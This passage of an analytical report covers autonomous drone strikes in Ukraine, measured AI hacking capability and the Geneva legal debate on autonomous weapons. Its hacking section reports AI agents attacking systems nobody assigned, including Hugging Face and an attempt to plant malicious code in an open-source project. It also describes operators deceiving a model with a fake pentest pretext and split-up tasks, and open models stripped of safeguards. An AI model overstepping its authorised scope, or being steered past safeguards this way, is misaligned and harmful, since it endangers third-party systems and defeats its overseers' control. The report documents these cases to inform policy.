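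On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a Kyiv shopping centre and killed at least four people. The strike fits Beskrestnov's description, but a navigation error or a pilot aiming at the building could also explain it. No public evidence shows that software chose the shopping centre.

Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using cheap, widely available parts such as a single-board computer that costs about $100. She also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours and believes Russia is using the city to test and calibrate AI guidance.

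Missiles and guns still work against drones that ignore jamming. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that his forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation". Beskrestnov said that all the missiles that work against these drones are imported (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

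### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest public case of a weapon choosing its own target and killing people dates from 6 July 2026, when a small winged Russian drone, a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), the New York Times reported in August that AI had guided the drone, and experts believed these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

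Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick the final target (Tu.no, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, 2026). Inside the Molniya they found a small Nvidia computer and object-recognition software, which was unencrypted, so they could read the code (Katola, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, 2026).

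This is much better evidence than the UN panel offered for Libya, because it includes a date, a place, three known victims and a physical computer with its software. But the many news stories about the strike are based on a single newspaper investigation, which relied largely on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon also depends on how precise its instructions were. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed it towards a specific place. If they picked the petrol station and the software only steered, the drone resembled the Bumblebee. If they picked an area and the software chose the station within it, the drone was an autonomous weapon by almost any definition. The investigators' conclusion about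 the final target supports the second reading.

CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reported that the AI-guided Russian drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, and that fragments killed the three civilians. A piloted drone could have crashed in the same way, so the deaths do not show that the software mistook civilians for soldiers.

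### Why wreckage and video seldom settle the question

Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but seldom how its crew used it on a given day, because the same camera, computer and recognition software can serve a pilot who clicks on a target or a drone that searches alone. The difference may be one setting, and the explosion may destroy the memory that recorded it. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were also lucky that the code was readable. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts its drone software to stop Russia from copying it. That encryption would also hinder anyone trying to find out how a Ukrainian drone picked its target.

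Video has a similar weakness. Another drone filmed the Bumblebee hitting the building, but such footage doesn't show when the pilot let go of the controls. A long-range drone that turns towards a building over Kyiv may be steered by its own software or by a pilot connected through a mesh network. To tell which, an investigator would need the crew's orders and control logs, or a recording of the radio traffic at that moment. The attacking army holds the orders and logs and has little reason to share them, which also makes it hard to check whether states are keeping to limits.

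### The military case and the known failures

Ukraine's main argument for autonomous weapons is that Russia has many more soldiers. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim is to take their own troops out of direct combat. Machines do not tire or panic, and a new operator can learn to use an autonomous mode within a day. Ukraine can also save on equipment if one or two drones do the work of eight or nine.

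The argument that weapons need autonomy to react quickly is strongest in air defence, where a missile may arrive before a person can respond. It is weaker for attacks on buildings or parked vehicles, which usually leave time for a person to check the target. A better argument for autonomy in those attacks is that heavy jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, and the drone may then miss unless it can finish the attack by itself. This justifies letting software steer towards a target that a person has chosen, but does not by itself justify letting software choose the target.

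*Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (Misson, 2026) reports that some experts argue autonomous weapons are safer, while the Red Cross vehemently opposes using AI weapons with no human involved. A drone that reliably recognised tanks might well hurt fewer bystanders than one whose pilot had lost the video feed. No published figures from Ukraine compare civilian casualties from autonomous and piloted drones, so the claim that autonomous weapons are safer remains untested.

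CSIS lists several technical problems, including sensors that fail in bad weather and software that struggles to follow fast-moving or camouflaged targets. It also says AI can see through camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye, which suggests that performance depends heavily on conditions. Engineers have to keep retraining recognition software on new footage from the front because the enemy changes its disguises. When CSIS did its interviews, swarms of drones that coordinate their attacks among themselves had been tried only in small experiments.

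Similar caution applies to the hit rates. Landing within a "reasonable radius" may be good enough against a trench with only soldiers nearby, but in a city, a drone that lands a few metres from its target can kill bystanders.

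## How much hacking can AI do without a person?

In tests, the best AI models can now carry out an entire break-in on a simulated company network without human help. In the real attacks that investigators have described, AI does much of the hacking, but people still usually pick the victims and supervise. Outsiders can also measure this ability better than autonomy in weapons. AI companies and a British government institute publish hacking scores, sometimes with the cost of each attempt, while armed forces seldom publish tests of their autonomous weapons.

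### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a series of stages, although an intruder may repeat or skip some. In the table, AI has done a stage "alone" if software chose and carried out the steps itself.

| Stage | What it involves | Has AI done it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | Deciding whom to attack | Rarely, and mainly by accident during tests |
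| Reconnaissance | Finding out which machines and accounts the victim exposes | Yes, in tests and real attacks |
| Entry | Using a flaw or a stolen password to reach a first machine | Yes in tests; in real attacks, sometimes after a person approves |
| Spreading | Gaining more privileges and reaching other machines | Yes in tests; in real attacks, sometimes after a person approves |
| Theft or damage | Copying, altering or locking data | Yes in simulations; in the best-documented real case, people decided what to take |
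| Staying hidden | Escaping the defenders' notice throughout | About half the time in tests |

Models do worst at staying hidden. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model on short tasks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evading detection. The evasion score barely improved from its predecessor's 51%, while the other scores rose.

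### From DARPA's contests to simulated networks

Seven machines competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, on a simplified operating system designed for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last.

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and produced patches for 11. Because the contest was about defence, a system only had to show that a flaw existed and repair it, and did not have to break into a network.

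The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how well they can hack on their own by having them attack simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model did much better in such simulations than earlier models. It was the first to complete The Last Ones. It also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles in a standard type of hacking contest, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

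A newer version of the same model soon completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. These networks had no defenders, and AISI gave the models access at the start, so the tests did not measure whether the models could break in.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the next models "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

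### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes the best-documented real attack by AI agents. In September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, got into a small number of them.

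Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, approved the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take.

The operators had deceived the model by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

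The estimate of 80 to 90% measures effort, and a person who makes four decisions in an operation may still control it. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. The law firm suspects that the most capable attackers may use other models to avoid being watched.

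### A network with no planted way in

After Mythos Preview, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research. The network follows many recommended security practices. AISI's designers had deliberately left a weak path into their earlier ranges for models to find, but not into this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they spent five months on it. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

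| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

All three models come from OpenAI. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), so members of the public would not get the same results. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

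All 23 completed runs succeeded, which is very unlikely to be luck, but they were all against the same network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* lists several ways that network was easier to hack than a real one. No security team was watching it, so the models' weakness at staying hidden did not matter. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

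The NCSC warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards. It expected that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection would help only if they responded in time.

### Does "hardened" mean the same thing to every tester?

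OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" cyber risk, the first of its models to get that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working exploits, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model's training data had included such material, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The model scored 39.0% on that version and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. While working on the newer flaws, the model found and used two unreported ones.

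In Irregular's largest test, models try to achieve set goals on real, current software and devices, again without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra achieved 86 of 226 goals, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra achieved 63% of the goals that Irregular had expected to be easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". Its better results on hard goals than on medium ones suggest that people are not good at predicting what will be difficult for a model.

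Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed were not enough to attack fully hardened targets successfully. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's rating, partly because the two tests differed. In Irregular's browser test, the model took control of one part of a browser after the testers had switched off the browser's main protective barrier. In an expert-led assessment, OpenAI found that the model could get past that barrier and run commands on the computer itself. AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating, but Zero Energy is a company network, and such a network can follow good practice and still be much easier to break into than a modern browser. It is therefore hard to interpret a rating based on such a threshold without knowing which targets were tested.

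### Agents that attacked the wrong target

In several tests in 2026, models attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into such systems during the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

In one case, agents working on ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, then built a simulation in which models could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none.

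AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own evaluations, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

These incidents are the clearest examples of hacking in which software chose the victim. They also weaken the case for a rule that only requires a person to name the target, because the testers had named one and the agents attacked others.

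### The attacks of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets an AI model run security tests on a network. Within weeks, attackers were using it for real break-ins. Its code disappeared from GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 8 October, but the tool kept spreading. A survey of internet data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

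On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining frameworks for such attacks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold for later. According to Martin, ARTEX was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission.

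The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). (Under an executive order, the bureau now writes "super intelligence" for AI.) It described "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. AI helped with every stage of these campaigns, from reconnaissance to data theft. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that the US cyber defence agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

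People still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of a report by The Hacker News. Most of these attacks are therefore more like the 2025 espionage campaign than like Zero Energy.

Neither agency gave a number of attacks, and the FBI named no victims. It is also hard to tell from outside whether AI is behind an intrusion. The FBI looks for signs such as very fast decisions and quick changes after a failed attempt, but an ordinary script could produce some of these. Part of any rise in AI-assisted attacks may also come from existing attackers switching to AI, in which case the rise would overstate the growth in total attacks.

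The attacks in autumn 2026 were not novel, which is reassuring about that period but is little evidence of what the strongest models could do. Most attackers were using cheaper, weaker models, and old flaws were enough to get them in.

### How soon can anyone do this?

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but nobody can do this for an open model once people have copies.

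In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so Epoch's estimate implies that an open model with similar skill could appear around May or June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable capability to reach open models during 2027.

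Safeguards do not slow the spread of AI hacking capabilities much. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Users can also remove the safeguards a model has. Open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

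Restrictions on the best closed models cannot keep an ability scarce for long, but half a year is enough for software makers to find and repair many flaws before most attackers can look for them. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing in June that open models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. Half a year is, however, a very short time in diplomacy. States discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years before they agreed on a working characterization. In that time, one hacking ability after another would have spread from a few laboratories to anyone who could download a model.

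### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search for flaws, and defenders are using it heavily. Mythos alone found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Richard Horne, head of the British NCSC, said in November 2026 that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne still expected many more incidents, because AI lets attackers exploit old flaws on a scale that was "once unimaginable".

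Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix and exploit it on systems that have not yet been updated. Epoch AI demonstrated this in October with Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. A software company may manage that, but a hospital that must test each update first, or a factory with equipment whose manufacturer has gone out of business, probably cannot.

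Defenders also have more to lose from an agent's mistakes. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely, and cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attack is a technical problem while defence is a political one. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another, but a defender whose agent shuts down the payroll system has damaged their own organisation. Few managers will let software take that risk without asking them. The FBI advises them to accept some of the risk by letting systems cancel stolen passwords and isolate machines automatically, with a person reviewing the action afterwards.

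AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, gives a more hopeful account of defence, in which AI strengthens systems in advance, detects and investigates intrusions, and automates the response. Better detection would be particularly valuable because models are still poor at hiding their activity. A commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI suggests that if both sides had comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage would come more from work where people still add something, such as operations against physical equipment or the use of insiders.

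For the next year or two, attackers will probably gain more than defenders, because an open model can reach them before patches reach every old system. The makers of widely used software are the main exception, since they can search their own code for flaws before release and send a fix to millions of users. Operators of power and water systems are worse off because they often run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off for repairs. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and blames organisations that bought "tech on the cheap" for leaving weaknesses that AI can now find.

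## Does existing law already govern weapons and cyber tools that act alone?

International humanitarian law (IHL) binds people who use an autonomous weapon just as it binds people who use a rifle, and governments meeting in Geneva affirmed this by consensus in September 2026. They disagree about whether IHL's general rules are precise enough for a weapon whose user does not know what it will hit. For hacking, lawyers dispute which operations IHL covers at all, and a different set of rules applies in peacetime.

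### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to a United Nations transcript. It agreed that human control is important for complying with international humanitarian law, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods.

This position has a respectable legal argument behind it. The rules of war are general so that they can apply to weapons nobody has invented yet. An attacker who cannot tell roughly what a weapon will do cannot verify the target or weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and so is not permitted to launch it. Britain argued that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated advantage. In its view,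 armed forces put those judgements into practice through measures of control.

The ICRC accepts much of this. It told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly (United Nations transcript). It did not regard this requirement as new. The ICRC and Russia therefore agree that the law requires some human control, but disagree about how much of it states should spell out together.

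Türkiye went further than Russia in limiting what the September report means. On the last day of the talks, it said the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to a United Nations transcript. It also said the word "must" in the report reflects only the obligations each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it refused to accept that the report describes settled customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

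This reservation weakens the claim that existing law is enough, because not every army is bound by the same law. Austria wants an agreed text partly for that reason, and warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) found that governments weigh more factors than they express in the talks, so the debate looks like a simple choice between a treaty and no treaty.

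### The bus that had carried soldiers

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a civilian bus qualifies only while the army is using it. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries military personnel for a while and returns to purely civilian use before a weapon strikes it.

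Suppose a commander learns at 9 a.m. that the enemy is moving troops along a valley road in a certain model of bus, and launches a munition to search for that model. At 9:30 the soldiers get out and the buses return to their normal routes. At 10 the munition finds one of the buses, which still matches the target profile because its appearance hasn't changed.

IHL requires attackers to call off an attack that proves unlawful. But if nobody is watching, nobody will learn that the bus is civilian again, so the precautions have to come before launch. The commander could have limited the flight to ten minutes, kept a video link open or used a different weapon. A court might well decide that launching without any of these precautions was unlawful. But it would have to decide for itself how long a flight was too long, because IHL sets no time limit and requires only the precautions that were feasible.

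Older weapons have a similar problem, since soldiers may leave a building while a cruise missile is on its way. But the missile's crew had at least studied that building, whereas the munition's crew had studied only a type of bus. If the commander had chosen a particular bus, the weapon would fall outside paragraph 25 of the September report, although the passengers would be in just as much danger. General IHL covers both cases, so new rules should add to it rather than replace it.

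The ICRC's solution is to allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which are much less likely to become civilian objects while the weapon is in flight. The restriction would be a real military disadvantage, because enemy forces also move supplies in ordinary lorries and take over ordinary houses. An army could still attack these, but not with autonomous weapons.

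### Should machines be allowed to target people?

A soldier becomes legally protected from attack by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC (2026) notes that this can happen rapidly before a strike. An autonomous weapon's software would have to distinguish a wounded soldier lying still from a soldier waiting in ambush, and recognise surrender by someone who may have no white flag and cannot see the drone.

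The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It therefore proposes banning weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It also fears that police forces would use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary.

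In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Austria told the September preparatory meeting that it heeded their call for negotiations and wanted a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

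Governments that oppose a ban can reply that the law already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. If so, a ban would matter only where an autonomous weapon could be used lawfully, such as along a stretch of trenches with no civilians nearby. The ICRC openly wants to go beyond existing law. Its former president, Peter Maurer, said new rules were needed both to clarify that law and to supplement it, partly for ethical reasons (ICRC).

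Landmines offer a precedent. International humanitarian law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks before many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. According to the ICRC, states first tried restrictions and precautions, then moved to a full prohibition. It is much easier to tell whether an army has used a banned mine than whether it took every feasible precaution with a permitted one. But the United States, Russia and China, which are among the countries most able to build autonomous weapons, never joined the mine ban.

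### How much judgement, and when?

In the last week of talks, the chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because it feared that readers would treat the old phrase as a single concept requiring continuous supervision of the weapon. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the design of a system, its operating limits and the decision to activate it.

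Singapore objected to a proposal that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation, citing air defence, where nobody would have time to intervene. But the same rule also has to cover a munition that circles for an hour, and wording loose enough to work for a ship's gun would be almost meaningless for that munition.

Bangladesh worried that a draft phrase allowing people to exercise control "directly or indirectly" could let human involvement become remote or procedural. It also disliked wording such as "can limit", which might make safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the listed measures as obligations that already exist or that must all be met together. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary for autonomous weapons, though the details would vary with the attack.

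Even the ICRC acknowledged that the measures set no maximum area or flying time, so armies could set very different limits under the same general rules. One army could let a munition search a field for ten minutes, another could let it search a district for a day, and both could say they had complied.

### Three versions of the Geneva text

Switzerland and many other states want a "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. The table compares how three texts did this: the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025, the draft report the chair circulated on 7 July 2026, and the final report.

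| Issue | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited systems | No use of systems that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit; states "shall refrain" from making or transferring systems that cannot comply | Similar prohibitions, including the one on manufacture and transfer | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply remain; the paragraph on manufacture and transfer is gone |
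| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with due regard for ethics | "Human judgement and control", with four detailed measures | "Control and human judgement"; no reference to ethics |
| Duration, area and targets | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks; use only against "military objects" | Practical measures of control, but no restriction to military objectives by nature | Measures of control remain; the chair's summary mentions no restriction to particular kinds of target |
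| Predictability | Those responsible must be able to anticipate and control effects adequately | Systems must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | All four terms are gone; people must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects |

The ICRC cites the December phrase "military objects" as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but a government could read it as covering any lawful target, including a bus full of soldiers. None of the three versions bans weapons that target people.

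The wording on predictability went back and forth between drafts, although the table might suggest that governments weakened the text steadily. An earlier draft required the effects of the weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The December version omitted this requirement, and Human Rights Watch complained about the omission in January in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). By July the four terms were back. On 3 September the chair revised the paragraph, and Chile objected that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three (United Nations transcript). The final report contains none of the four terms.

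In another United Nations transcript, one delegation urged caution because the terms have separate technical meanings, and said what matters is that a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform a person's judgement. This is a reason to define the terms more carefully, but not to delete them. The ICRC (2026) argues that AI makes autonomous weapons much less predictable, especially AI that may respond differently to the same situation. IHL requires commanders to anticipate a weapon's effects, which they can hardly do without some idea of how reliably it works.

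### What the press reported, and what the drafts contained

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards on the last day. The article is right that the words "predictable" and "reliable" were removed, along with the reference to ethics, and Human Rights Watch gives the same account.

A third claim, the Post's report that the two countries also deleted a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack, is more doubtful. The December draft contained no such requirement. It called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly of the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. A person could do that before launch without seeing any individual target. A duty to review every target would also have ruled out autonomous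 weapons. The Post may have been describing a late proposal, or summarising the December wording too loosely.

Some deletions came before the last day. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer in the version of 3 September. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had (United Nations transcript). Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand and others regretted the decision. The deletion matters because the remaining prohibitions concern use, so they apply only once a government has the weapon and is fighting a war.

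Human Rights Watch also writes that the final text refers only to IHL and no longer to international law as a whole. A week later, the chair instead described it as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include human rights law, since that continues to apply during wars. Bangladesh and Panama had argued for keeping a broader reference, while Israel had warned that it would import obligations from other areas of law. Under either description, the text does not protect people whom police attack with autonomous weapons in peacetime.

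The United States may have objected less to some of these safeguards than to making them international. Tan (2026) writes in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, another summary of the Post's report, that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objected when the December draft said states "should" conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations", because many states are already legally required to conduct them.

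A traditional legal review suits a weapon that stays the same after the army buys it. Lawyers can examine a shell's blast and accuracy and decide how soldiers may use it, but a drone's recognition software may change every few weeks. The December draft called for a further review of changes with a "significant impact" on how the system finds and attacks targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant". Deleting it would close a loophole, but a front-line unit might then need a review for every minor update, and would probably stop asking for them.

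Lawyers must also decide which equipment counts as part of the weapon, since paragraph 25 covers combinations of weapons and other technology. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that a network may use one sensor to find a target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can fully specify the combination in advance. Equipment that is not a weapon might need a review simply because it can feed data to one. It is unclear whether the governments intended this.

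Article 36 does not require states to publish the findings of their weapons reviews, and other governments cannot object to a review that a state keeps private. The reviews therefore do little to reassure an army's enemies, though they are a useful check for an army that wants to obey the law.

### Who answers for the deaths?

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes. He considered a machine that learns from experience and does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned about this risk, and they did not control what the machine learned. The commander gave an order, but the machine chose the target. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons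 would be unethical.

Sparrow anticipated the reply that a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do is responsible for that decision. Commanders accept responsibility for shells that might miss, but he thought it unfair to treat a machine's own choice the same way. His argument is therefore strongest for machines whose behaviour nobody can foresee. It is weaker for a radar-seeking munition, because the crew knows what it will look for and can decide where it flies.

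Command responsibility closes only part of the gap. It makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about. A machine cannot commit a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime to prevent or punish. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander directly with launching an indiscriminate attack, but war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and courts have accepted recklessness for only some of them. A commander who tested the weapon carefully would have committed no crime if it unexpectedly hit civilians.

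A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is found guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a party that violates its rules liable for compensation where the case demands it, but victims seldom have a court where they can claim it. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed holding states liable for serious violations of IHL by autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted wilfully. She borrowed from tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause, sometimes even if they were not careless. Her 2022 article with the same main title extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts of war, with or without autonomous weapons.

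Crootof's proposal would help victims and give governments a financial reason to buy safer weapons. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone to be morally answerable, and a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of fighting. But ordinary wars also produce deaths for which nobody is criminally guilty, as when an American Patriot battery shot down British airmen in 2003. Autonomous weapons could make such cases much more common, which is a better reason for concern than the idea that they create a new kind of gap.

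The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and called for a responsible chain of human command. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the principle but added that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. Under this principle, a government cannot blame its software, but a prosecutor would still need some other basis for deciding which officer to charge.

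### When is hacking an attack?

IHL applies to hacking only in connection with an armed conflict. Even then, many of its most important rules concern "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the most widely used guide to how this applies to software. A group of experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, and it does not bind any state.

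The manual defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Stuxnet would qualify if a state used it in a war, but copying emails would not.

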